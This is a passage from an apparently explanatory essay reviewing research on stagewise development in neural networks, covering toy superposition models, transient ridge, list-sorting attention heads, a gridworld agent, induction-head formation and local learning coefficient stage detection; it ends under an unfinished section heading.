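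One route went from four-cornered solutions to the pentagon and then to a variant that Chen and colleagues call 5⁺. The ordinary pentagon represents five features and outputs zero for the sixth. The 5⁺ solution doesn't represent the sixth feature either, but it outputs the feature's average value, 1/12. This lowers the loss by (1/12)², or about 0.007, which is the whole difference in loss between the two solutions.

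| Solution | Treatment of the sixth feature | Loss | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | outputs zero | 0.0687 | 7 |
| 5⁺ | outputs the average | 0.0618 | 8.5 |
| Hexagon | represents it | 0.0482 | 8.5 |

Going from the pentagon to either of the other solutions raises λ by 1.5. A researcher who saw only the λ curve couldn't tell whether the network had learned to represent a sixth feature or just to guess its average. The loss distinguishes the two, but only because Chen and colleagues already knew what each level meant. In this network, it is easier to identify the solution by plotting the six arrows.

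The polygons that hold most of the posterior also produce the plateaus in training, but the Bayesian and gradient-descent routes diverge at the pentagon. With the 1,000 examples used for training, the posterior already favours the hexagon, while the longest SGD route that Chen and colleagues list ends at the pentagon 5⁺. They say the jump to the hexagon may have a low probability at each step. Someone who used the posterior to decide which structure to look for would have looked for a hexagon, which didn't form in these runs.

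How a researcher defines a transition also matters. Lakkapragada repeated the timing test on 60 toy superposition networks, smoothing each loss curve and flagging segments that made up at least 10% of the total drop. The fitted line sloped upwards, but it sloped downwards under a cruder rule that omitted the smoothing. Lakkapragada called the test inconclusive, which seems right, and the reversal is a reason to be cautious about any result that depends on one way of marking boundaries.

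### A general solution that appears and then fades

*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) studies a solution that disappears before the end of training, unlike the structures in the examples so far. The task is a form of in-context learning, in which a model works out what to do from examples in its input without changing its weights.

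Each input sequence contains 16 pairs (x, y). Each x is a list of eight random numbers, and each y is a weighted sum of them plus a little noise. The weights, called the "task", stay the same throughout a sequence. The model has to predict each y from its x and the earlier pairs. Carroll and colleagues drew the tasks from a fixed set of M tasks, and varied M from 1 to 32,768. They also trained a model that received a fresh task in every sequence.

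There are two natural ways to make these predictions:

- **Ridge regression** assumes that the weights could be almost anything, and estimates them from the pairs seen so far by least squares with a mild pull towards zero. It works on new tasks.
- **The memorising predictor** assumes that the task must be one of the M training tasks. It averages their weights, giving more influence to the tasks that fit the pairs seen so far.

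Suppose each input is one number instead of eight, the training tasks have slopes 1 and 3, and the model is given the pair (1, 5) from a new task with slope 5. At the experiment's noise level, ridge regression estimates a slope of 4.4. The memorising predictor estimates 3, the closer of the two training slopes.

For any finite M, the memorising predictor has the lowest possible loss on the training distribution. Its advantage shrinks as M grows, because a larger set of random tasks is closer to an unlimited supply.

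Carroll and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with 2.65 million parameters. With M up to 128, the fully trained models behaved like the memorising predictor. From M = 362 upwards they behaved like ridge regression, and at 182 and 256 they were in between. In the runs with M from 16 to 128, loss on new tasks first fell towards the ridge level, then rose again as the models specialised in the training tasks. Panwar and colleagues had noticed this earlier, and Carroll and colleagues named it "transient ridge".

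A researcher with only the final checkpoint of such a run would find a memoriser, with no reason to suspect it had once come close to a general method. This is probably the best argument in these experiments for saving checkpoints. The case doesn't quite match Nanda's idea of a vestigial organ, which would remain in the finished network. Carroll and colleagues compared outputs and didn't analyse the weights, so it's unclear whether any of the ridge mechanism survives, or even whether the model ever performed ridge regression in a recognisable way.

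The loss on new tasks reveals the change well, but researchers have to think of testing new tasks. Carroll and colleagues also used a method that doesn't require this. They ran every checkpoint of every model on the same 512 sequences, recorded each checkpoint's predictions as one list of numbers, and used principal component analysis to find the directions in which these lists varied most. The second direction closely matched the difference between ridge regression and the memorising predictor, although neither predictor was used in the analysis. The paths of the intermediate runs bent towards ridge regression before turning away.

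Of these experiments, this one comes closest to discovering a mechanism from its development, but it has two weaknesses as a search method. The first two directions together explained only 27.5% of the variation, and Carroll and colleagues needed the two ideal predictors to interpret what they saw. They also pooled runs at many values of M, whereas someone studying a large model usually has one run.

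The main experiment in this study instead used the LLC to test an explanation of why ridge comes first, and estimated it only for fully trained models. If ridge is simpler but less accurate than memorising, the free energy formula favours ridge early in training and the memorising solution later. The estimates broadly fit this explanation. The λ of the memorising models increased with M and crossed the λ of the ridge model at about the values of M where transient ridge begins.

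The estimates levelled off above M = 32, which surprised Carroll and colleagues. They suggested that the trained models may only partly achieve the memorising solution. The formula also implies that models should eventually leave ridge at every finite M, but those with M of 362 or more never did. Insufficient training, limited capacity, or a real difference between SGD and Bayesian learning could explain this. These results don't test whether an LLC curve would have shown the change as it happened, although Hoogland and colleagues did track the LLC through training in a similar regression transformer, and divided that training into stages LR1 to LR5.

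### Two heads that divide the work

In *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, Urdshals and Urdshals (2025) looked at attention heads directly. Their main model has one layer, two heads and no MLP. It receives ten different numbers between 0 and 50 in random order and has to output them sorted. Callum McDougall had already worked out the mechanism. From the current number, a head attends to the smallest number in the list that is larger and copies it to the output.

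Urdshals and Urdshals tracked the loss, the LLC and the matrix that shows which numbers each head copies. During the first hundred steps or so, the model learned to sort, the loss fell steeply and the LLC rose. Then both curves flattened, and the two heads copied overlapping ranges of numbers. Later the heads divided the numbers into separate ranges. As they did, the loss fell further and the LLC fell too.

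So the detector, λ, does fall when the heads specialise. It still fell when Urdshals and Urdshals removed weight decay, though the pattern in the heads was noisier. In a version without layer normalisation, λ was also more informative than the rank of the attention matrices, another measure of complexity. The rank fell a long way while the model was only 20% accurate, but λ began to fall later, when the heads split the range.

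A model with a single head also showed a slight fall in λ, even though a single head has no others to divide the work with. A fall in λ therefore doesn't reliably indicate specialisation, and the size of the fall may matter.

The final mechanism changed when Urdshals and Urdshals reduced the average gap between neighbouring numbers in the sorted lists from 4.7 to about 2.2. The heads began to split the range as before, but one head's share kept shrinking until one head copied every number and the other partly suppressed the copying, which is known as copy suppression. λ fell as the share shrank and reached its minimum as copy suppression began. Removing the suppressing head from the final model didn't affect accuracy and raised the loss only slightly.

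After seeing the model adopt one arrangement and then abandon it, the researchers asked what in the data could cause that, and tested the spacing of the numbers across many datasets. Smaller average gaps produced smaller ranges within each head. At a similar average gap, more variable gaps favoured splitting over copy suppression. The history of the run helped the researchers form a hypothesis about the cause of the mechanism, but it didn't save any work in locating the heads, because there were only two.

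Urdshals and Urdshals chose the stage boundaries by looking for a combination of changes in the curves and in the heads' matrices, including changes "visible by eye". They acknowledge that they would have missed the stage in which the heads overlap if they had placed boundaries only at peaks and troughs of the measured curves, as Hoogland and colleagues did. That stage explains what the later specialisation replaced. They could see it because they already knew which matrices to look at, so they did not identify the stages from the LLC curve alone.

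### Opposing staircases in a gridworld

The sorting study used the measured curves to help set its stage boundaries. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues defined the stages by the agent's behaviour instead, so their LLC estimates are a more independent check.

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and receives rewards. Here the agent is a mouse that gets a larger reward the sooner it reaches a piece of cheese on an 11 × 11 grid. A network with 15 convolutional layers chooses its moves. In the main LLC experiment, the cheese was in the top-left corner in about 40% of episodes and could be anywhere in the other episodes. There are only 14,520 possible states, so the researchers could calculate the agent's regret exactly. Regret is the best achievable average reward minus the agent's average reward.

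They classified a checkpoint by measuring how far its action probabilities were from those of each idealised strategy:

| Phase | Behaviour | Mean λ over 25 models | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | moves up or left at random, wherever the cheese is | 28 | 6 |
| 2 | heads for the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 | 47 |
| 3 | goes straight to the cheese | 329 | 85 |

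Regret goes down in steps while λ goes up in steps, a pattern the researchers call "opposing staircases". The differences in λ are large and appear across independent runs, which is good evidence that the LLC can detect a change of strategy outside supervised learning. The mean λ values come from checkpoints inside each phase, so they show that the plateaus differ but not how precisely λ identifies when the transitions happen. The separate training curves do show λ rising rapidly at the transitions.

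Elliott and colleagues chose these settings to maximise the share of runs with two transitions. When they gave later rewards more weight, some agents skipped the second phase and went straight from random moves to chasing the cheese. The sequence of stages therefore depends partly on the training settings, and a researcher can't assume that a second run will pass through the same stages.

λ also drifted downwards late in the third phase of every run, while the agent's behaviour and regret barely changed. The authors attribute this to SGD finding a simpler internal representation of the same strategy. If so, λ is detecting something that behavioural tests would miss. But they didn't analyse the network's internals, so the drift could be a useful signal or a nuisance, and this experiment can't tell which. They propose estimating λ for separate layers to find out more.

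The second phase also has some relevance to safety. If training stopped there, the agent would look competent whenever the cheese was in the corner but would often miss it elsewhere. Its designer would need to test other positions to discover this, much as someone studying transient ridge needs to test new tasks.

### How much these cases can support

Toy models are good for finding faults in a detector because researchers can check its results against a mechanism they already know. The grokking network shows that a drop in test loss can come after the circuit has formed, and the polygon network shows that two different changes can produce the same jump in λ. Researchers could easily miss faults like these in a language model.

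λ can rise or fall at a developmental stage. It rose when the polygon network and the gridworld agent acquired new behaviour, and fell when the modular addition networks generalised and the sorting heads specialised. A detector that looked only for increases would miss half of these cases. Carroll and colleagues note that lower-order terms in the free energy can account for falls, but this flexibility also lets a researcher fit the theory to a curve after seeing which way it went.

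The successes are weaker evidence, because researchers mostly chose these tasks for their conspicuous transitions. How far to trust a detector also depends on how often it responds when nothing of interest has formed. None of these studies measured that rate, but the single-headed sorter suggests that it isn't zero.

Stage detection also can't save much search effort in these models, because a researcher can examine two heads, or plot six arrows, without being told where to look. Nearly all of a toy model's loss comes from one task, so a new mechanism visibly changes the average loss, which may not happen in a language model with its thousands of subtasks.

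## Induction heads: what forms, when, and what controls the timing

Induction heads are the best-known case of a single mechanism that shows up in a language model's average loss. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues found that the loss curve bends as these heads form, and in small models they showed which heads were responsible (*In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, 2022).

### The two-head circuit

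An induction circuit needs two attention heads in different layers. In the sequence A B C A B ?, where each letter is a token, they predict C as follows:

1. At every position, a previous-token head in an earlier layer attends one position back. It copies the token there into the residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads from and adds to. Position 3 then holds both its own token, C, and the fact that B came before it.
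2. In a later layer, the induction head forms a query from the current token, the second B. It compares the query with keys that carry the previous-token information. The best match is position 3, because that position follows a B.
3. The head attends to position 3 and copies its token to the output, which raises the probability of C.

A standard one-layer transformer can't do this because, without the earlier head, the key at position 3 contains no information about the B before it. With both heads, the rule works for any tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training.

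Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research tested this account in two-layer models without MLPs, in a comment published with the paper. Replacing the previous-token head's attention with exact attention to the previous position prevented 99% of the increase in loss that removing the head would cause. A simple rule for the induction head prevented about 65%, and letting the rule match two preceding tokens, as the sequence above allows, prevented another 10%. The account therefore describes the previous-token head almost completely but misses part of what the induction head does.

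### Two scores

The prefix-matching score measures step 2. A researcher shows the model a block of L random tokens twice in a row, and records how much attention the head pays, from each token in the second copy, to the token that came next in the first copy:

prefix-matching score = (1/L) Σ a(i, i − L + 1), summed over positions i = L + 1 to 2L.

Here a(i, j) is the attention from position i to position j. In A B C A B C, L is 3, so the fifth token should attend to the third. A head that always puts all its attention on the correct token scores 1. The tokens are random, so knowledge of language doesn't help.

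Olsson and colleagues also required an induction head to raise the probability of the token it attends to. In their models with more than 16 layers, a few heads matched prefixes well but lowered that probability, so a test based on attention alone would have misclassified them. Passing both tests shows how a head behaves, but not which circuit produces that behaviour. In GPT-2, for example, some induction heads seem to work by copying the position of an earlier token and attending to the position after it.

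The in-context learning score is the whole model's average loss on the 500th token of a text minus its average loss on the 50th, so it is negative when the extra context helps. A gap of 0.4 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms) means the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. Computing this score requires no knowledge of heads, unlike writing the prefix-matching test, which requires knowing what induction is.

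### Four changes in one window

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training, with one run each. Six were full-scale language models with 13 million to 13 billion parameters. The rest had between one and six layers, some with MLPs and some without. In models with more than one layer, four things changed together early in training, at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens:

- The gap between the 50th and 500th tokens grew from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4, then stayed there for the rest of training.
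- Induction heads formed, as measured by the prefix-matching score.
- The loss fell more steeply for a while, which left a small bump in the curve. This was the only place where the curve wasn't convex.
- The per-token losses changed direction. Olsson and colleagues recorded each snapshot's loss on the same 10,000 tokens and plotted the main directions of variation, much as Carroll and colleagues later did with regression models. The path turned sharply in this window.

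The one-layer models showed none of these changes.

The researchers also compared the model's predictions before and after the window on the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*. Most of the differences were at repeated tokens. The model got better at completing "Dursleys", which appears several times, and worse at predicting "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. This comparison suggests that the new mechanism copies earlier tokens, which could have narrowed the search before anyone had looked at an attention head.

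The learning-rate schedule is a possible confound for the timing. In the small models, the window came at about 1 to 3 billion tokens, and the learning rate rose until 1.5 billion. The schedule can't be the whole explanation, because the one-layer models had the same schedule and no bump.

### Causal evidence in small models, timing in large ones

Olsson and colleagues had 200 snapshots of each small model and were able to ablate every head. They set a head's output to zero while keeping the attention patterns of later heads unchanged. In the models without MLPs, almost all the in-context learning came from induction heads, from the start of the window to the end of training. They considered the same test only suggestive for models with MLPs, where heads and MLPs can contribute jointly.

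They also changed the architecture to make induction easier. In their "smeared key" models, each head can mix the key at a position with the key before it:

k_j ← s k_j + (1 − s) k_(j−1), where the head learns a value of s between 0 and 1.

Smeared keys supply what the previous-token head normally provides, so one layer should be enough for in-context learning. One-layer models with smeared keys did acquire it, and two-layer models with them acquired it earlier than usual. This is good evidence that the induction circuit controls the timing, since the intervention targets the one thing a single layer lacks.

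The evidence for the full-scale models is mostly that the changes coincide, and the snapshots are too sparse to show how closely. Each model had 14 or 15 snapshots, with the number of training steps doubling from one to the next. The four smaller models in this series had snapshots at about 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens, with only one inside the window. Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for the full-scale models. But in the 13-billion-parameter model they found heads that passed the copying test on random tokens and also helped to translate between languages, which makes a broader role plausible.

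They also raised an alternative explanation that the large-model data can't exclude. The model may learn at this point to combine heads across layers in general, with induction heads being one of several results. A larger model has more heads available for the other results.

### One jump, three causes

An induction circuit should form abruptly because its parts depend on one another, as in the earlier two-component toy model. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues looked for these parts experimentally in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024). They trained a two-layer model without MLPs on sequences of two labelled characters followed by a third character to label. The third character always came from the same class as one of the first two, and labels were assigned at random in each sequence, so the model had to use the context. It first learned to guess between the two labels in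 the sequence, which gave 50% accuracy, and its accuracy later jumped to 99.99%.

Clamping overwrites some activations with chosen values throughout training while gradient descent trains the rest of the model as usual. For example, researchers can give the model perfect attention to the previous token from the first step. If the jump disappears when one part of the circuit is present from the start, that part had been delaying the others. Comparing ordinary checkpoints can show that two parts developed together, but not that one delayed the other.

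Singh and colleagues applied this to a model with one induction head:

| Supplied from the start | Left to learn | Loss curve |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | the whole circuit | plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 iterations |
| attention to the previous token | everything else | similar |
| all of layer 1's part | matching and copying in layer 2 | drop over about 75,000 iterations |
| copying to the output | layer 1 and matching | short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 iterations |
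| layer 1 and copying | matching | closer to a smooth exponential |
| layer 1 and matching | copying | smooth exponential |

They concluded that three subcircuits interact: one copies the previous token in layer 1, one matches the query to the key, and one copies the label to the output. Most earlier work had treated label copying as easy.

In the toy model, the product of the strengths takes much longer to rise when there are more components. If every strength starts at 0.01, the product reaches 0.5 after 0.7 units of time with one component, 4.6 with two and 99 with three. Every component can therefore be improving steadily during a long plateau.

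The same jump can also be late for different reasons. Singh and colleagues delayed it by increasing either the number of character classes or the number of labels. Using clamping, they found that more classes slowed the matching subcircuit but not copying, and more labels did the reverse. The delay looks the same on the loss curve in both cases. The experiment used a small synthetic task, so a language model's jump may divide differently, but it shows that a single jump in the loss need not correspond to a single event inside the network.

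Their ablations also show that someone who uses a stage to choose components, then tests heads one at a time, might wrongly conclude that none of them matter. All eight heads in the full model's second layer showed some induction behaviour. Removing the strongest lowered accuracy by only about 1%, and removing any other single head did almost nothing. But the strongest head could reach 98% accuracy when it was the only one left on.

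### Three parameters out of 19

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) approached the same question mathematically in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*. Their simplified two-layer transformer receives N item-label pairs, then has to give the label for one of the items. With D-dimensional vectors, the model has 28D² weights, or about 115,000 for D = 64.

They proved that training can change these weights in only 19 independent ways, whatever the size of D. The proof assumes that all weights start at zero, that each step uses the gradient over the entire data distribution, and that rotating the random vectors for items, labels or positions doesn't change that distribution. Under these conditions, the gradient can only scale certain fixed patterns in the weight matrices, and the scaling is described by 19 numbers, which they call pseudo-parameters. When they trained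 the model with ordinary SGD, the final weights had the predicted structure.

Only three of the 19 grew large, and together they make up the induction head:

- **α** makes each label attend to the item just before it.
- **β** makes the final item attend to the label that has retrieved a matching item.
- **γ** copies that label to the output.

These pseudo-parameters correspond closely to the three subcircuits that Singh and colleagues found by clamping. When Muşat and colleagues froze the other 16 at zero, the induction head formed in nearly the same way and slightly sooner.

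By training only these three parameters and making some further assumptions about the inputs, they could also prove the order in which the parameters grow. γ grows first. An untrained attention layer returns an average of the context, which includes the right label, so passing this average to the output already lowers the loss a little. β grows next, using the weak trace of each item that an untrained first layer leaves at its label. α grows last, and quickly, once β and γ have grown enough to make it useful. The time γ takes to emerge is proportional to N, while the times for β and α are proportional to N².

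So the previous-token step, which comes first when the circuit runs, is the last to form here. I'm not confident the order would be the same in a language model. Attending to the previous token also helps with other predictions there, so a previous-token head may form before any induction head exists.

### Predicting when the heads form

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, asked whether someone could predict the timing before training starts. They fitted three straight segments to the curve of the best prefix-matching score and took the first bend as the emergence point. From 35 models, they obtained

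U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 C^0.62),

where U is the number of updates before emergence, B is the number of sequences in a batch and C is the number of tokens in a sequence. Multiplying by BC gives the number of training tokens:

N = e^13.26 B^0.63 C^0.38.

Doubling the batch size therefore cuts the number of updates by about 23% but raises the number of tokens by about 55%. With batches of 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, the formula predicts emergence after about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. With batches of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, as in the public Pythia models, it predicts about 390 updates, or 820 million tokens. These settings also affect whether a run's saved checkpoints capture the change.

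Predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of 0.986. This somewhat overstates the formula's accuracy, because both counts contain the known factor BC, which varied enormously between runs. The test on models left out of the fit is a better guide, and there the formula usually explained 80 to 90% of the variation. Model size made no detectable difference between 50 million and 7 billion parameters, but the evidence above 350 million comes only from Pythia models with the same batch size and sequence length.

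The formula is less accurate for the small models of Olsson and colleagues. They used about a million tokens per update in sequences of 8,192, for which it predicts emergence at about 370 million tokens, but the observed window began at about a billion. Those sequences were longer than any used to fit the formula, and the learning rate took 1.5 billion tokens to reach its full value, compared with 10 million in Aoyama and colleagues' models. The formula has no term for the learning rate, so it probably needs refitting before use with a different training recipe.

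The effect of sequence length seems to contradict Muşat and colleagues' finding that longer contexts delay the formation of induction heads. But Muşat's task has only one prediction per sequence, so extra pairs are only distractors. In ordinary text, a longer sequence also gives the model more repeated phrases and more predictions to learn from at each update. Aoyama and colleagues suggest that these benefits dominate in their setting.

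Data determine whether the heads form at all. Aoyama and colleagues varied two quantities in artificial text with natural word-pair statistics. Frequency is how often a token A returns after an earlier A B, and reliability is how often B then follows it again. They summarised the boundary for forming induction heads as

reliability = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378).

At a frequency of 0.1, B has to follow about 37% of the time, and at 0.01 about 89%. Reliability matters more than the total number of repeats. Heads formed at a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, but not at a frequency of 0.3 and a reliability of 0.1, although both settings repeat the same number of pairs. In natural text, reducing the share of passages with repeats made the heads form more gradually but had no significant effect on when they began to form.

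### Did the jump lead anyone to the mechanism?

The jump marked a mechanism that researchers already knew about, induction heads. Many of the same people had described them in an earlier paper, after working out from the weights of trained two-layer models how those models compute their predictions. According to the contribution notes, Chris Olah then discovered the bump in a two-layer model, had the idea of checking which per-token losses changed most across it, and connected it to in-context learning.

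The bump therefore helped researchers learn what the heads were for and how much of a small model's performance depended on them. It didn't help them find the heads, which they identified with the prefix-matching score from the earlier analysis. This largely agrees with Nanda's view that the finished network should be studied first, though his account leaves out how useful the training history was for showing that the circuit mattered.

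I think someone who didn't know about the circuit would quite likely have found it this way, at least in models without too many redundant heads. The per-token losses point to repeated text, and even the largest of the small models had only 72 heads to ablate while testing on such text. But nobody has tried the search without already knowing about the circuit, and a researcher could also have tested the finished model on repeated text without any checkpoints.

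### How much in-context learning the heads explain

Olsson and colleagues hypothesised that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in large models. Later work is less favourable to this hypothesis, and how well it holds depends on what "in-context learning" means. The term can mean lower loss on later tokens than on earlier ones, which is what their score measures, or few-shot learning, where the model performs a task after seeing examples in its prompt.

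In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose outputs carry a compact representation of the task. To find function-vector heads, they gave a model examples with shuffled answers, replaced one head's output with its average from correct examples, and measured how much the right answer's probability rose. They then ablated each type of head in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

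Many heads score fairly highly on both measures, so an ordinary ablation of induction heads also removes some function-vector heads. When Yin and Steinhardt kept the top 2% of function-vector heads, removing induction heads from models above a billion parameters hurt few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while keeping induction heads still hurt few-shot accuracy badly. Induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads for loss on later tokens in models above 345 million parameters, though the difference shrank with size.

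The importance of each type of head also depends on position in the text. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports that the damage from removing function-vector heads levels off after the early tokens, while the damage from removing induction heads keeps growing. In models that gained layers during training or reused them in a loop, induction heads eventually became the more important type for predicting later tokens. Function-vector heads still mattered more for few-shot tasks in every model compared.

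Induction heads remain essential for some tasks. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), removing all of them reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on artificial token sequences and severely impaired a model with 3 billion. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found a second kind of induction head that copies whole words or concepts. When they removed the token-level heads, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have copied exactly.

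Ablating a single head can have a much weaker effect. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports that removing the top induction head significantly affected copying in three small models, but had weak or non-significant effects in the GPT-2 family. Removing the MLP in the same layer did comparable or greater damage. Redundancy like that in the character-labelling model may partly explain the weak effects, so they don't show that induction heads as a group are unimportant.

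On this evidence, induction heads explain exact copying well, account for a good part of the benefit of long contexts, and contribute little to few-shot accuracy in models of 1 to 7 billion parameters. These studies don't establish how much induction heads contribute in the much larger models now in use.

Yin and Steinhardt also found that many function-vector heads begin as induction heads. Their induction scores rose early in training and then fell as their function-vector scores increased, and no head made the opposite change. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that induction helps the model learn the more complex function-vector mechanism. If so, the early window is useful for finding heads that will matter later, but a researcher who labels heads by what they do then will get some of their final functions wrong.

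## Stages found by the local learning coefficient in two small transformers

Induction heads are a good first test of the LLC in a language model, because researchers already have scores that show when the heads form. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, estimated λ throughout the training of two small transformers. They divided each run into stages using only the λ curve, then looked for what changed in each stage.

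One transformer was a language model with two layers of eight attention heads, no MLPs and about 3.4 million parameters. It trained for 50,000 steps on about 5 billion tokens. The learning rate stayed constant, so the timing is not complicated by a learning-rate schedule, as it is in Olsson and colleagues' models.

The other was a regression transformer with two layers of four heads each, MLPs, and 51,717 parameters in total. Its training problem was like the one in the transient ridge experiments, except that each x was a list of four numbers, each sequence held eight pairs, and every sequence had a new task. It trained for 500,000 steps.

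### From a curve to stage boundaries

Hoogland and colleagues found the boundaries as follows:

1. Estimate λ at many checkpoints. Use the same random noise and batches each time, so that less of the difference between checkpoints is due to chance.
2. Fit a smooth curve through the estimates with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that allows for noise in the individual points.
3. Calculate the slope of this curve against the logarithm of the training step.
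4. Place a boundary wherever the slope is zero. If λ pauses and then continues in the same direction, the slope may only come close to zero. In that case, place a boundary where the slope is within a chosen tolerance and closer to zero than at neighbouring points.

The slope against log t is t times the slope against t. If λ drifts by 0.0001 per step, the slope against log t is 0.1 at step 1,000 and 1 at step 10,000. Both slopes are zero at the same peaks and troughs, but a slow drift late in training is less likely to count as a plateau when the slope is measured against log t.

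The boundaries also depend on the checkpoint spacing, the amount of smoothing and the tolerance. Once a researcher fixes these, the procedure needs no further judgement, which is an advantage over placing boundaries partly by eye, as Urdshals and Urdshals did for the sorting models.

It's less clear why plateaus in λ should mark boundaries in a language model. In *Stagewise Development in Neural Networks*, a post accompanying the preprint, the researchers concede that a language model's loss doesn't pass through a series of plateaus and that its gradients never come close to vanishing. Their working hypothesis is that the model reaches a critical point for some subset of the data, and that the λ curve responds to this. A boundary would then mean the model had finished learning something about one kind of text while still learning about the rest. They say this needs more theoretical work.

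### The language model

| Stage | Steps | Main change | Measurement that identifies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | learns which token tends to follow which | predictions approach the bigram frequencies |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | learns common longer sequences and uses position | n-gram scores improve; removing position information raises the loss |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | previous-token heads begin to form | two first-layer heads attend more to the previous token |
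| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | induction heads form | prefix-matching scores rise in two second-layer heads; the in-context learning score improves |
| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | none identified | none |

A bigram is a pair of adjacent tokens. At the end of stage LM1, the model's predictions were about 0.3 nats from the bigram frequencies in the training data. The model had learned, for example, that "te" is often followed by "ll". Hoogland and colleagues suspect that the model's small vocabulary made this stage more prominent. Its vocabulary has 5,000 tokens, compared with about 50,000 for GPT-2, so each common bigram appears more often.

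For LM2, they took 1,000 common n-grams (sequences of n tokens) of each length and measured the loss on the last token. They divided the average loss at the same position in ordinary text by this n-gram loss, so the score doesn't rise just because the model has improved at using context in general. They also removed the positional embedding, the parameters that encode each token's position. This barely changed the loss until step 900, then began to raise it.

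The heads that later became induction heads also started to connect with first-layer heads near the start of LM2. The evidence is a composition score, which compares what a first-layer head writes to the residual stream with what a second-layer head reads when it forms its keys. The characteristic attention patterns didn't develop until LM3 and LM4, more than 5,000 steps later. The circuit was therefore partly in place well before it was visible in the model's outputs or attention patterns.

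This early connection would not have been enough to identify the circuit, because the future induction heads also composed with other first-layer heads, and those connections weakened only later. But the early connection complicates Murfet's guess that a researcher can understand a structure at the transition without tracing its formation. A researcher who compared checkpoints only around LM4 could find the finished connection but would probably think it formed later than it did.

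LM4 ran from about 0.87 to 1.74 billion tokens, close to the window of 1 to 3 billion in Olsson and colleagues' small models. But for these batches of 100 sequences of 1,024 tokens, the formula that Aoyama and colleagues fitted to larger models predicts emergence after about 1,400 steps, roughly a sixth of the time it actually took.

Hoogland and colleagues also trained a one-layer model for comparison. At step 900, like the two-layer model, it reached its best bigram score, began to use position and started improving on the same n-grams. This was the one-layer model's second boundary, because its λ had already peaked at step 400 and then fallen. The same change in behaviour can therefore follow a rise in λ in one model and a fall in another.

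### The regression transformer

| Stage | Steps | Main change | Measurement that identifies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| LR1 | 0–1,000 | predicts from the average task | average squared prediction approaches zero |
| LR2 | 1,000–40,000 | learns to use the earlier pairs | later predictions in a sequence improve relative to the first |
| LR3 | 40,000–126,000 | normalization weights before the output collapse | many of these weights go to zero |
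| LR4 | 126,000–320,000 | the collapse spreads to earlier layers | normalization weights there shrink |
| LR5 | 320,000–500,000 | none identified | none |

In LR1, the model ignores the examples and makes the best prediction possible without them, which is zero because the average task is zero. Hoogland and colleagues checked this interpretation on separate models trained with finite sets of tasks, where the average is not exactly zero. Those models came closer to predicting from the average task than to predicting zero.

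LR2 shows that a change can happen far from a stage boundary. The model started to learn from its context in the first half of this stage. By about step 23,000, it had stopped getting better at using the pairs after the fourth, though it kept improving on the earlier ones for the rest of training. The next boundary came 17,000 steps later. Near-plateaus in λ suggest that LR2, LR3 and LR4 could be divided further, so the number of stages depends partly on the tolerance.

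The changes in LR3 and LR4 concern layer normalization. A transformer of this kind standardizes the residual-stream vector before each attention or MLP layer and before the output, then multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight and adds a learned bias. In LR3, a large fraction of the weights before the output rapidly went to zero, so the model's output depended on only a handful of the 64 coordinates. In LR4, the same happened in earlier normalization layers, most noticeably the one before the first attention layer.

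Over these two stages, the model kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones. It was trained without weight decay, so the collapse, unlike the cleanup phase in grokking, didn't come from an explicit penalty on large weights. The learning rate may have affected the timing, since it rose until step 250,000, partway through LR4, and then fell.

### Stages in which λ falls

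λ fell during LM3, LR3 and LR4. In *Stagewise Development in Neural Networks*, the researchers loosely interpret a rise in λ as the formation of new structure and a fall as compression, in which the model discards information while performing as well as before.

This is reasonable for LR3 and LR4, but the simple version of the free energy account doesn't predict it. A solution that is simpler and at least as accurate should have dominated the posterior from the start, so there would have been no later shift to it.

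Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that a bias towards solutions with lower λ drives the collapse, and that the collapse happens late because training by gradient descent differs from Bayesian learning. For example, if the normalization weight and bias for one coordinate become exactly zero and the next matrix has 64 outputs, 64 of that matrix's weights no longer affect the result. At half a unit per unused parameter, λ falls by roughly 32.

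The real weights only get close to zero. The exact λ is defined in the limit as the loss tolerance goes to zero, so a weight that is merely small may not reduce it at all. The estimate, however, can fall as directions flatten, even if none becomes completely unused. According to the earlier formula for the estimator's bias, a direction of curvature 0.2 contributes half as much to the estimate as a steep one, with the settings used for this model.

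Hoogland and colleagues don't claim to have shown that any of this causes the fall. They say the collapse might not explain all of it, and that a causal explanation would also need a better theory of how SGD relates to Bayesian learning. The timing is only suggestive, since the token embedding also began to lose a dimension during LR2, when λ was still rising, though more slowly from about that point.

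The researchers called the fall in LM3 mysterious and suggested that it might be related to interactions between heads. An explanation based only on the induction circuit is less likely because the one-layer model's λ also fell shortly before a bump in the loss, and an ordinary one-layer transformer can't form that circuit. The researchers didn't investigate the one-layer case closely.

### How much searching the stages would save

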